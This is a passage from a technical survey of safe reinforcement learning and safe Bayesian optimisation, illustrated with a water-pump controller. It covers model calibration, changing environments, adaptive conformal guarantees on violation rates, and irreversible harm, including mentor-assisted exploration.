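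Their shield also drops the risk budget to keep the calculation manageable. It allows an action if, with the best choices afterwards, the next h steps are safe with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those closest to the safest. It ignores past risk, so with θ = 5% the agent may take an action with an immediate 5% risk, return to a safe state and take the same action again. After 20 such actions, the chance of at least one violation is 64%, even if every probability is exactly right. A risk budget of 5% would be used up after the first action. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may reach states where no action meets the limit. Their shield limits the risk of each decision over a short horizon, and limiting the risk of the whole run would require a separate argument.

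### From the theorem to the program

Most of the proofs about continuous systems assume *calibrated* models, whose error bands contain the true dynamics at every state and action with probability 1 − δ. Gaussian processes are calibrated if the kernel and the norm bound are correct. But their computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so the larger tests use *ensembles*, groups of neural networks trained separately to predict the next state. The agent uses disagreement between the networks as a measure of its uncertainty. No theorem in these papers shows that ensembles are calibrated.

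| Work | Model in the theorem | Model in the larger tests | Source of prior knowledge in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Gaussian process with a valid norm bound | Ensemble that learns from camera images | 200,000 steps during which unsafe behaviour carries no penalty |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Calibrated model of dynamics with a known norm bound | Ensemble | A simulator, or recorded data |
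| Vignola and colleagues | Gaussian process, with M functions | Five neural networks | For a real racing car, 25,000 steps driven by a safe policy |

Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. If none of the pump's data come from near the resonance at setting 47, five networks may all predict a smooth curve across that setting, and their disagreement will be close to zero where the danger is greatest.

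Even a good ensemble is a small sample. Suppose, generously, that the true dynamics were statistically no different from the five networks. For a policy chosen without looking at the networks, the true cost would exceed all five predicted costs one time in six. With 30 models, this would happen one time in 31. If the agent instead searches for policies that look safe under those particular models, the true cost will probably exceed all the predictions more often.

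Even with Gaussian processes, the programs differ from the proofs in other ways. In their main tests, Vignola and colleagues drew a fresh error at every step instead of drawing complete functions in advance. This is faster, but their theorem does not cover it. The change matters because a real model error tends to repeat. If the system neither damps nor amplifies errors, an error of 0.01 that always points the same way adds up to 1 over 100 steps, whereas independent errors of that size typically add up to about 0.1. In a separate comparison, the version closest to the theorem also had no violations, though it too used only 30 functions. Both versions discouraged violations with a fixed penalty rather than strictly forbidding them.

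The researchers acknowledge most of this. Vignola and colleagues call their neural version an "empirical heuristic" that does not inherit the theorems' guarantees. As and colleagues say that safety is impractical for a network with random initial weights and no prior knowledge, and they defend the 200,000 unprotected steps as a stand-in for data collected under supervision. That comparison fits a pump on a test bench, but the safety claim then begins only after the phase in which the agent has learned least. Even then, their neural version had far fewer violations than other methods, but it did not eliminate them.

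A second reply is that the ensembles work in practice, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports that their uncertainty estimates were reliable. On the racing car, Vignola and colleagues found that an agent that took all five networks into account stayed within budget, while one that used only their average incurred higher costs. This is good evidence that disagreement between networks helps indicate danger, but weak evidence for a confidence level, which concerns whole runs of learning. Vignola and colleagues' test had three safe runs, which rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence, and their budget also allowed light contact with the tyres. The five runs of SOOPER on the car rule out only failure rates above 45%.

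Both As and colleagues and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also point to *recalibration*, which adjusts a model's predicted uncertainty to match its errors on held-out data. Their theorems would extend to any model calibrated in the required sense. But recalibration matches uncertainty to error on average over the available data, while the proofs require confidence bands that hold everywhere at once, including in states the agent hasn't visited.

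## When the environment changes

Most of the guarantees so far give a reading from last year the same weight as one from today. But pipes corrode and customers change their habits, so a safety certificate based on past data eventually stops being valid.

### How long a certificate lasts

Suppose the controller has certified a margin of at least 0.5 at some setting, and the engineers know that the margin changes by at most D = 0.01 per step. After n steps without a new reading, the margin is still at least 0.5 − 0.01n, so the certificate lasts 50 steps. Without a known limit on the change, the margin could vanish at the next step, so the certificate covers no later steps.

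Past data cannot supply the missing limit, for the same reason that readings inside the safe set cannot rule out a steep drop outside it. A waterworks where a valve fails tonight may have had the same readings until now as one where nothing changes. The engineers can study how fast the margin changed over the past ten years, but they must assume the eleventh year will be similar.

Drift also limits how precisely the controller can estimate the margin. A reading that is i steps old may be off by up to 0.01i in addition to its noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of the latest n readings has an error of up to about 0.26/√n from noise (with 99% probability) and up to 0.005(n − 1) from drift. The sum of these bounds is smallest at about nine readings, where it is 0.13. Averaging 100 readings would give a bound of 0.03 if the pump didn't change, but gives 0.52 with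 this drift.

A drift limit suits slow changes such as corrosion, but not abrupt switches such as a repair crew closing a main. If the margin can jump by 1 once a year, at an unknown time, then D must be 1 at every step, and a margin of 0.5 does not guarantee safety at the next step. Theorems about abrupt switches therefore usually assume a limit on their number or total size, and allow some violations.

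### Changes that the agent causes

The agent's own actions can also change the environment. Higher water pressure may lead customers to install stronger showers, which cause larger surges. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) writes the chance constraint for such cases as P_x(violation) ≤ ε, where the distribution P_x depends on the decision x.

Suppose the violation probability at setting x is xy/1,600 percent, where y is the setting customers are used to, and the limit is 1%. While customers are used to 30, the controller estimates from its data that any setting up to 53 is within the limit. It moves to 53, customers adapt, and the risk rises to 1.8%. The controller detects the increase and goes back to 30. Once customers adapt to 30, its new data again indicate that 53 is within the limit. The controller therefore keeps switching between 30 and 53, although only settings up to 40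 stay within the limit after customers have adapted to them.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier methods rely on this kind of repeated retraining. They aim for a stable policy, meaning the best response to the environment it has produced. A different policy might earn more in the environment that policy would produce. To choose 40 at the outset, the engineers would have to know how customers respond to pressure, which adds another premise.

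### A safe set that can shrink

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, adapt SafeOpt to a margin that drifts. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, treats time as a second input. Its kernel multiplies the usual one by a factor that fades with age:

k = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²) · exp(−(t − t′)² / 2τ²).

With τ = 15, as in one of their tests, this factor is 0.61 for a reading 15 steps old and 0.01 for one 45 steps old. At each step, the algorithm also widens its earlier intervals by D in both directions before combining them with the new ones. It certifies a setting x′ if some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies

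ℓ_t(x) − L|x − x′| − D ≥ h.

SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, but TVSafeOpt can. In a simulation where the safe region moved back and forth, the starting point was sometimes unsafe. TVSafeOpt removed it from the safe set at those times, while SafeOpt kept it.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set is safe at every step. It requires a norm bound for the margin as a function of both setting and time, a slope limit L, a known drift limit for each step, noise with light tails, and a starting set that is safe at time zero. The multiplier β again depends on how much the readings could reveal about the function. Because the function keeps changing, there is always more to learn about it, so β grows roughly with the square root of the running time and the controller becomes more cautious. The safe set can also become empty, and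 then the algorithm stops. A waterworks cannot always stop pumping, so it would need a backup policy that does not depend on old readings.

Li and colleagues also simulated a gas station with three compressors, where demand, operating conditions and wear changed over time. TVSafeOpt's safe set contained 73.9% fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's, but it covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt lost 74.9% more reward.

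If the theorem's premises had held, TVSafeOpt's safe set would almost certainly have contained no unsafe decisions. The appendix on the experiments gives a version of the algorithm without L or D, because such limits are hard to estimate. In that version, the kernel and the norm bound B have to limit the drift instead. By the same inequality as for slopes, a norm of at most B implies a change of at most B/τ per step, which is 0.33 for B = 5 and τ = 15. Engineers who choose B and τ therefore also set a drift limit, perhaps without noticing.

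### A budget for change

A *variation budget* V limits the total change in an environment over K episodes, whether gradual or sudden. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, assume that the agent knows V. Their agent restarts its estimates at regular intervals to limit how long old data can distort them.

A rough calculation shows how often the agent should restart. If it restarts every n episodes, learning from scratch adds a loss of about √n each time, or K/√n over K episodes. Old data add a loss per episode of at most the change since the last restart, which sums to at most nV over the whole run, where V is the total change. The two losses are equal when n = (K/V)^(2/3), which makes each about K^(2/3)V^(1/3). For a million episodes and V = 1, the agent should restart every 10,000 episodes, and each loss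 is about 10,000. For V = 1,000, it should restart every 100 episodes, and each loss is about 100,000.

Ding and Lavaei prove bounds of this form for both lost reward and net violation, assuming that some policy satisfies the constraint by a known amount in every episode. Their V also includes changes in the best policy. If each episode adds the same amount of change, V and the bound both grow in proportion to K, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

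The theorem covers the net total, so a safe winter can offset an unsafe summer. Ding and Lavaei defend this measure with the example of energy systems, where supply and demand may only need to balance in the long run. They also say that guaranteeing little or no violation is difficult or impossible without knowing how the environment will change.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, nevertheless report zero violation, though only for the expected net total. The agent achieves this by aiming for a slightly stricter constraint, and one version of the method works without knowing V. The theorem applies only when K is large enough. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 1, the condition for their main algorithm requires more than 10⁵⁷ episodes.

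### What no algorithm can do

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that an agent can guarantee both safety and nearly the best reward only if there is some limit on how the environment changes. Their example is a game, which can be restated in terms of a pump. Each day is calm or rough, and the pump's controller must choose a bold or a cautious timetable before it knows which. Its average penalty must not stay above zero in the long run.

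| | Calm day | Rough day |
|---|---|---|
| Bold timetable | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious timetable | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

A controller that is always bold meets the constraint and earns 1 per day if at most half of the days are rough. Suppose an opponent sends rough days until the controller's share of bold days falls to three quarters or less, then sends an equal number of calm days, and repeats this. If the share stays above three quarters, the rough days never end and the controller's average cost approaches 0.5 or more. If the share does fall that far, the calm days that follow bring the proportion of rough days back to half, so always being bold would have met the constraint. When those calm days end, the controller has been bold on at most seven eighths of all days, so it has earned at least 1/8 per day less than it could have.

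The result shows that no algorithm can guarantee both safety and a reward close to the best achievable in hindsight. Safety alone is still possible, because a controller that is cautious every day always satisfies the constraint.

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, relax this result by measuring how much the environment changes. They compare each episode's average rewards and costs with those of one fixed environment and add up the differences. C is the smallest total that any fixed environment gives. Up to other factors, their algorithm keeps both the lost reward and the gross violation to about √K + C. In the game above, C grows in proportion to K, so the two results are consistent.

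C and V measure change differently. If the environment jumps by 1 halfway through a million episodes and stays there, V is 1 but C is 500,000. If it jumps by 1 for 100 episodes and then returns to normal, V is 2 and C is 100. Stradi and colleagues' bound is therefore useful for temporary faults, but not for corrosion or a permanent change in demand.

Unlike TVSafeOpt, their algorithm tries uncertain actions more readily in a less stable environment. This is because it uses the lowest plausible cost, as the algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang does, and its allowances grow with C. If the agent does not know C, a second algorithm chooses among copies of the first that use different values of C.

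Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study the simpler case of a single state, and their C counts only changes in the constraints. When the agent sees only the costs of the actions it takes, the violation is still at most about √K + C, but the bound on lost reward rises to √K + C√K. The algorithm for this case begins with about √K rounds of uniformly random actions. In a run of a million rounds, the pump would use randomly chosen settings for about the first thousand.

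### The period after a switch

A bound on total violations leaves their timing open, and they are likely to cluster after the environment changes, while the agent still acts on what it learned before. Suppose a controller has 1,000 readings with an average margin of 0.5, and the margin then drops to −0.5. If the controller averages all its readings, its estimate will stay positive for about another 1,000 steps, all of them unsafe. If it averages only the last 50, its estimate will turn negative after about 25 steps, but its estimates will be noisier when nothing is changing.

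Tomashevskiy proposes making the speed of recovery part of the safety requirement in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A neural network summarises current conditions as a point in an abstract space, and a second network forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. If the point is forecast to move farther than a threshold, based on the shifts the agent recovered from in training, the agent penalises risky actions more heavily while learning, and a shield allows only actions with a lower estimated risk.

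Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car merging into traffic, with ten random seeds. The traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every time step. The table gives the share of steps with a safety violation.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
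| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

The full method reduced early violations by about a third. But each 1,000-step window contains about 500 switches, so the test cannot show how the car recovers from a single one. The paper acknowledges that the windows overlap with later switches. The unprotected car had almost the same violation rate in both periods, so the data show no distinct temporary rise in violations after a switch. The figures for the penalty alone and the shield alone conflict with the paper's definitions, because the worst 1,000 steps cannot have a lower violation rate than the average 1,000-step window. The paper does not report how well the car performed its task.

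The guarantees also depend on the recovery threshold, which comes from past experience and therefore assumes that future shifts will resemble those in training and that the agent will still learn as quickly. The formula uses only the shifts from which the agent recovered, so if the agent recovered from ten large shifts and failed to recover from ninety, the failures would not lower the threshold. Tomashevskiy describes the guarantees as conditional, and the shield's guarantee covers only the predicted risk of the next step.

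In the other paper by Tomashevskiy, on forecasting safety constraints, conditions change only between episodes. As changes became more frequent, one learning algorithm's collision rate rose from 5.55% to 19.12% without the safety layer but stayed below 1% with it. In a comparison at one switching rate, the collision rate was 6.72% with a fixed constraint and 2.74% with a constraint adapted to current conditions. Adding forecasts reduced it only to 2.03%, probably because the simulator switches conditions at random. Adding error margins based on past forecast errors reduced it to 0.21%. These results come from three random seeds.

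### The cost of noticing a change

An agent that restarts only after a real change keeps more of its data, but it has to detect the change first. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, use a known lower bound on how long this takes. If false alarms may occur at most once every F steps on average, and F is large, the worst-case expected delay is at least about

ln F / KL.

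Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an observation's distribution after the change and before it, for the action that reveals the change best.

Suppose the controller can see only whether a violation occurred, and a change raises the violation rate from 1% to 5% per step. The KL divergence is then 0.041. With one false alarm per million steps, detection takes about 335 steps, during which about 17 violations occur. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 steps reduces this to about 167 steps and 8 violations. If violations never happened before the change, the first one reveals the change, but that violation may already be a serious failure, such as a burst pipe.

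A gauge that measures the margin makes detection much easier. If the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.5, and detection takes about 28 steps without any violation. This works only if the margin shrinks before it disappears and the controller takes readings at a setting where the change is visible.

Huang and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps taking its best-known action may be slow to notice changes that affect other actions, so it has to explore deliberately. Their algorithm concentrates on the actions that reveal a change most clearly. The proof assumes that the agent knows each action's distribution before and after the change, but not when the change happens or which actions it affects.

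Safe methods that rely on detecting changes have their own limits. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes a successful use of one such method on a quadcopter whose dynamics changed over time. Li and colleagues object that the method's trigger for restarting exploration from a backup policy may not fire reliably during a change. Mukherjee (2022), in *Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits*, combines detection and restarts with a guarantee, but the guarantee concerns reward. The agent's total reward must stay above a fixed fraction of what a default action would have produced, so reward accumulated earlier can offset losses from risky trials.

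For a pump, deliberate exploration means returning to settings whose certificates are about to expire. If the controller has certified setting 45 with a margin of 0.5, it must take a new reading there within 50 steps or it can no longer use that setting. Settings with the smallest margins need the most frequent visits, but they are also where exploration would cause harm first if conditions changed faster than the engineers assumed. The controller can avoid that risk by letting those certificates expire, but it then has to work back up from lower settings.

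## Guarantees on the long-run rate of violations

The guarantees for changing environments all require some limit on the change, and SafeOpt also requires a correct model of the margin. A controller needs neither if the engineers accept some violations and ask only that the share of steps with a violation stay close to a target α over a long run. The controller counts its violations and becomes more cautious when there are too many. This approach does not guarantee any limit on the risk at a particular step.

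### Conformal prediction

The idea comes from *conformal prediction*, which turns a program's single guesses into ranges that contain the true value with a stated frequency. Suppose a program predicts the drop in pressure each minute, and the engineers have compared 99 of its predictions with the actual drops. They sort the 99 errors by size and find the 90th smallest is 0.2. Their range for the next minute is the new prediction plus or minus 0.2.

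If the old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%, so the range contains the true value with that probability. This guarantee holds even if the program predicts badly, although the ranges are then wide. The guarantee fails when demand shifts, because new errors then tend to be larger than old ones.

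### The adaptive update

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target with a level α_t that changes after every step. The range at step t is wide enough to cover a share 1 − α_t of past errors. If the true value falls outside it, err_t is 1, and otherwise err_t is 0. The next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The level therefore stays steady when there is one miss for every nine hits.

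The proof needs only arithmetic. When α_t is below 0, the range includes every possible value, so a miss is impossible and the level rises. When α_t is above 1, the range is empty, so a miss is certain and the level falls. No step moves the level by more than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps and rearranging gives

(1/T) Σ err_t − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

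The gap between the realised miss rate and the target is therefore at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 0.091 after 1,000 steps and 0.0091 after 10,000. Most of this margin covers runs with too few misses, which are harmless here. The final level cannot be below −0.01, so misses can exceed the target by at most 0.11/0.01 = 11, for a total of at most 111 in 1,000 steps.

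The bound holds for every sequence of events, including one chosen by an opponent. Useless forecasts can also satisfy it. For example, a program that gave an unlimited range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time would meet a 10% target exactly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the bound a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

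### The cost of a steady average

Keeping the average close to its target makes the risk vary more from step to step. Suppose a forecaster knows the true distribution and misses with probability exactly 10% at every step. Over a million steps, its number of misses would still vary with a standard deviation of 300. The adaptive rule keeps the total between 91 below the target and 11 above it. To do this, it has to narrow its ranges after a lucky run and widen them after an unlucky one, even if nothing about the pump has changed.

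Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate when guaranteeing a long-run miss rate must make an algorithm less accurate at individual steps. Suppose the miss rate must stay within about T^(−β) of its target on every possible sequence of T steps. If β is at most 1/2, an algorithm can achieve this and, when the data are stable, still be about as accurate at each step as ordinary conformal prediction. If β is larger, its departures from the correct risk level must add up to at least about T^β. The rule with a constant γ has β = 1, so its risk keeps fluctuating however long it runs. A controller that narrows its ranges after a lucky run is taking more risk because the recent past was safe.

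### Safe optimisation without a correct kernel

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply the same idea to SafeOpt. They no longer derive the multiplier β_t of the safety intervals from a norm bound. Instead, they keep a running score v_t of excess violations, where err_t is now 1 if the setting tried at step t was unsafe:

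v_{t+1} = v_t + γ(err_t − α′).

The multiplier is 0 when v_t is 0 or less, 0.67 when it is 0.5, 1.96 when it is 0.95, and infinite once it reaches 1. With an infinite multiplier, the controller can use only its safe starting set. For a run of T trials, the internal target α′ is slightly below α:

α′ = (αT − 1 − (1 − v_1)/γ) / (T − 1).

The proof that the violation rate stays below α starts from the last violation of the run. The score must have been below 1 at that point, because otherwise the controller would have been using the starting set. Fewer than (1 − v_1)/γ + α′(T − 1) violations had therefore occurred before it, and adding the last one gives fewer than αT. The proof does not involve the kernel, the length scale or the norm.

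Suppose the pump's controller has 50 trials and a target of 10%, with γ = 2 and v_1 = 0. A violation on the first trial raises the score to 1.86, and the controller must keep its setting at or below 30 for the next seven trials.

This version requires exact knowledge of whether each trial was safe. When the gauge is noisy, Zhang and colleagues count every reading below a positive threshold as a violation. If the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold for 25 trials at a 90% confidence level is about 2.6 standard deviations, or 0.26 for the pump. The noise must be independent between trials, with a known limit on how often large errors occur.

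In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave both their method and SafeOpt a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for a substantial part of the 50-trial runs, while their method kept to its 30% target throughout. Their method also levelled off at 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

The conformal method compares less favourably when SafeOpt's premises hold. In runs of 20 trials with a correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value. The conformal method did slightly better, reaching 84.5%, but with a target that allowed a 10% violation rate. Stricter targets reduced its performance because it spent more trials in the starting set.

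### Extensions to control and learned policies

*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies this kind of update to a single variable that sets how cautiously the controller acts. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the update in a shield. A neural network scores the safety of each proposed action, and the backup policy takes over if the score, minus an allowance for the network's recent errors, is too low. In the long run, at most a fraction α of the steps taken by the original policy lead to a state whose score is below the required level.

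In simulated driving and navigation, this shield had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold. But the errors counted in the theorem are low scores from the network, so if the network consistently scores a dangerous state too high, the shield may record no error even when the car crashes. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" and do not assume that the backup policy is safe.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected harm in each round instead of the long-run rate. It starts with a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and limits how much more often a new policy can choose any action. Suppose the old policy chooses a high pump setting 2% of the time and the new one would choose it 40% of the time. A cap of five times the old probability reduces the 40% to 10%, which becomes 14% after rescaling so that the probabilities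 add up to 1.

To choose the cap, the agent reweights the old policy's data to estimate the risk under each possible cap and adds an allowance for one worst-case observation. It raises the cap until the estimate would exceed α. The expected harm is then at most α plus a term for how much one observation can change the cap. In a test where a small language model proposed artificial sequences, more than 80% of proposals were infeasible without the cap, while the capped versions closely controlled that share. The method needs no model of what causes harm, but it assumes that the distribution of situations the agent faces stays the same.

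### Bunched violations

A low average rate can still allow a long series of violations. In the forecasting example, the level α_t always stays between −0.01 and 1.01, so the number of misses in any period can exceed 10% of its steps by at most 102. If each step is a minute, a week can contain at most 1,110 misses out of 10,080 steps. If each step is a day, the same bound allows a miss every day for more than three months.

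The method of Zhang and colleagues has no lower limit on its score, so a long run of safe trials can offset many later violations. In a run of 1,000 trials with a 10% target, γ = 2 and v_1 = 0, the score after 900 safe trials is about −177. If conditions then changed, the controller could have 99 violations in a row before the rule forced it back to the starting set. Resetting the score to zero whenever it becomes negative would prevent this, and the proof would still hold.

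Violations can also be concentrated on particular people. A guarantee averaged over all cases is *marginal*, and one that holds for each kind of case is *conditional*. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) warns that people easily confuse the two. If one district has a tenth of a waterworks' customers, a marginal target of 10% could be met even if that district's supply always failed, as long as no other district's did.

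Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, measured such a gap in forecasts of household electricity use. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time on average, but only 64.6% of the time for the worst-covered tenth of households. Giving each household its own adaptive level raised the figure for the worst-covered tenth to 83.6%. But separate levels need enough data, because with the earlier settings each group can have 11 excess misses, so a group with only 100 steps could have a miss rate of 21%.

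### Violations that are unseen or seen late

The adaptive rule controls the rate of recorded violations, which can differ from the true rate. Suppose the waterworks checks a pipe in 20% of minutes and finds a violation in 10% of those checks. The true rate could be anything from 2%, if the unchecked minutes were all safe, to 82%, if they were all unsafe. Tu and Giesecke prove that the data cannot narrow this range without an assumption about which steps get checked.

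Checking at random solves the problem because the checked minutes are then representative. If the chance of a check varies but is known, the controller can divide each update by that chance, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes, and the guarantee holds in expectation. But if the checks are faulty, the recorded rate can still be wrong. A gauge that misses half of all violations will record a rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%.

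Some harms cannot be observed directly. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider a drug trial in which a new treatment must not work much worse than the standard one. Nobody can see how a patient on the new treatment would have done on the standard one, so the method estimates this from earlier patients. It must therefore again assume that those patients are comparable to the current ones, at least after reweighting.

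Delayed observations also weaken the bound. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ steps splits the update into τ separate sequences, each updated using only its own misses. With a delay of ten steps, the 11 excess misses in the earlier example become 110, so the miss rate after 1,000 steps could be 21% instead of 11.1%.

### When no cautious action is available

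The adaptive rule requires an option that cannot fail. A forecaster can always give an unlimited range, which contains every outcome, but a controller may have no such option, for example when a pressure wave is already so strong that the margin will disappear whatever the pump does. The method of Zhang and colleagues allows any change in the other settings, but its safe starting set must stay safe throughout.

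Tu and Giesecke consider the case where even the widest available range can miss. The level α_t then has no automatic lower limit, and the proof of the long-run rate fails. They restore it by assuming that the widest range misses with a probability somewhat below α at every step, whatever has happened before. For a pump with a 10% target, a cautious setting that fails 5% of the time would satisfy this assumption. If it failed 15% of the time, the controller could use it permanently and still exceed the target.

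### When a promised rate is useful

The rule responds to violations, so it cannot prevent the first one. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any target above zero, but the proof requires α′ to be at least zero, so αT must be greater than 1. The engineers must therefore be willing to tolerate at least one violation per run. If the first violation bursts the main and ends the run, the controller has no later steps in which to bring the average down.

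A guarantee on the long-run rate of violations works well for brief drops in water pressure that weaken showers for a minute. These drops do little damage, gauges in every district record them promptly, and a cautious setting restores the pressure. Engineers can therefore hold the rate near 1% even if their model is wrong and demand keeps changing. The same 1% guarantee does not ensure safety against burst mains or contamination that nobody measures, because it limits neither the chance of the first accident nor the damage that accident would cause.

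## Irreversible harm, asking for help, and bounds from competing theories

When harm is irreversible, a limit on the long-run rate of violations is not enough. The agent has to avoid the harm the first time, so it needs some information about an action before trying it.

### Two valves and no information

Suppose a controller must open one of two valves in an emergency. One relieves the pressure and the other bursts the main, and the controller cannot tell which is which. Say it opens the left valve with probability p. It then bursts the main with probability p if the left valve is the bad one, and with probability 1 − p if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so no rule can guarantee a lower risk of bursting the main than a coin toss.

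*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and groups earlier papers by the assumption they use to avoid it. Some assume the agent can recover from every error, for example because it restarts after each episode. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as a safe starting set, or let it ask for help.

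An agent that can choose to do nothing can stay safe, but it may not learn. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either abstain, which earns 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Suppose L = 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. The policy might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. The agent could therefore lose 999 by trying the policy once, or miss a total reward of 1,000 by always abstaining. Liaw and Plaut use this argument to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small average loss when every situation is that unfamiliar.

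If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the average loss of their cautious algorithm does shrink to zero. The algorithm uses the policy only within a limited distance of the familiar situation, and stops using it wherever the data show that it does harm. The algorithm still makes some mistakes, but the limit on distance also limits the harm they do.

### An agent that must try everything

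*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves a broader result about agents that keep learning indefinitely and are *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position, with probability 1. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard once no action there would do better.

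The theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these two conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with normal freedom of action in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself.

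The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a pump controller could run the pump at setting 100 for an hour on any day, but only ever does so five times. Imagine a second waterworks that behaves identically until the sixth such hour and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The controller never reaches the sixth hour, so it sees the same data and acts the same way in both places. In the second waterworks it passes up the maximum reward every day, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.

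The second waterworks is absurd, but a computer could simulate it, so the agent has to do well there too. The agent must therefore run the pump at 100 for an hour infinitely many times. If each of those hours has at least a 1% chance of bursting the main, the chance that the main survives n of them is at most 0.99^n. This bound is about 0.00004 after 1,000 such hours and approaches zero as n grows.

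A similar theorem covers agents that only have to perform optimally on average over time. It applies to events that stay accessible from situations making up a lasting share of all time steps.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem gives no date for the agent's destruction, which could come long after its useful life. It also does not apply to agents with a weaker goal. For example, AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, may eventually decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

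The paper illustrates this with a simpler agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, which the agent initially considers 50% likely. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1, and trying it once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

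Such an agent may never find a better action, and stopping does not guarantee safety either. Whether AIXI avoids traps or is drawn into them depends on its prior, as Ebtekar and Cohen note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026).

### Letting a mentor explore

Another weaker goal is to do at least as well as a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* presents an agent called Mentee, which hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

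In a test on a grid of 100 cells, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is safe only when it explores, and a wrong prediction can still destroy it when it acts on its own.

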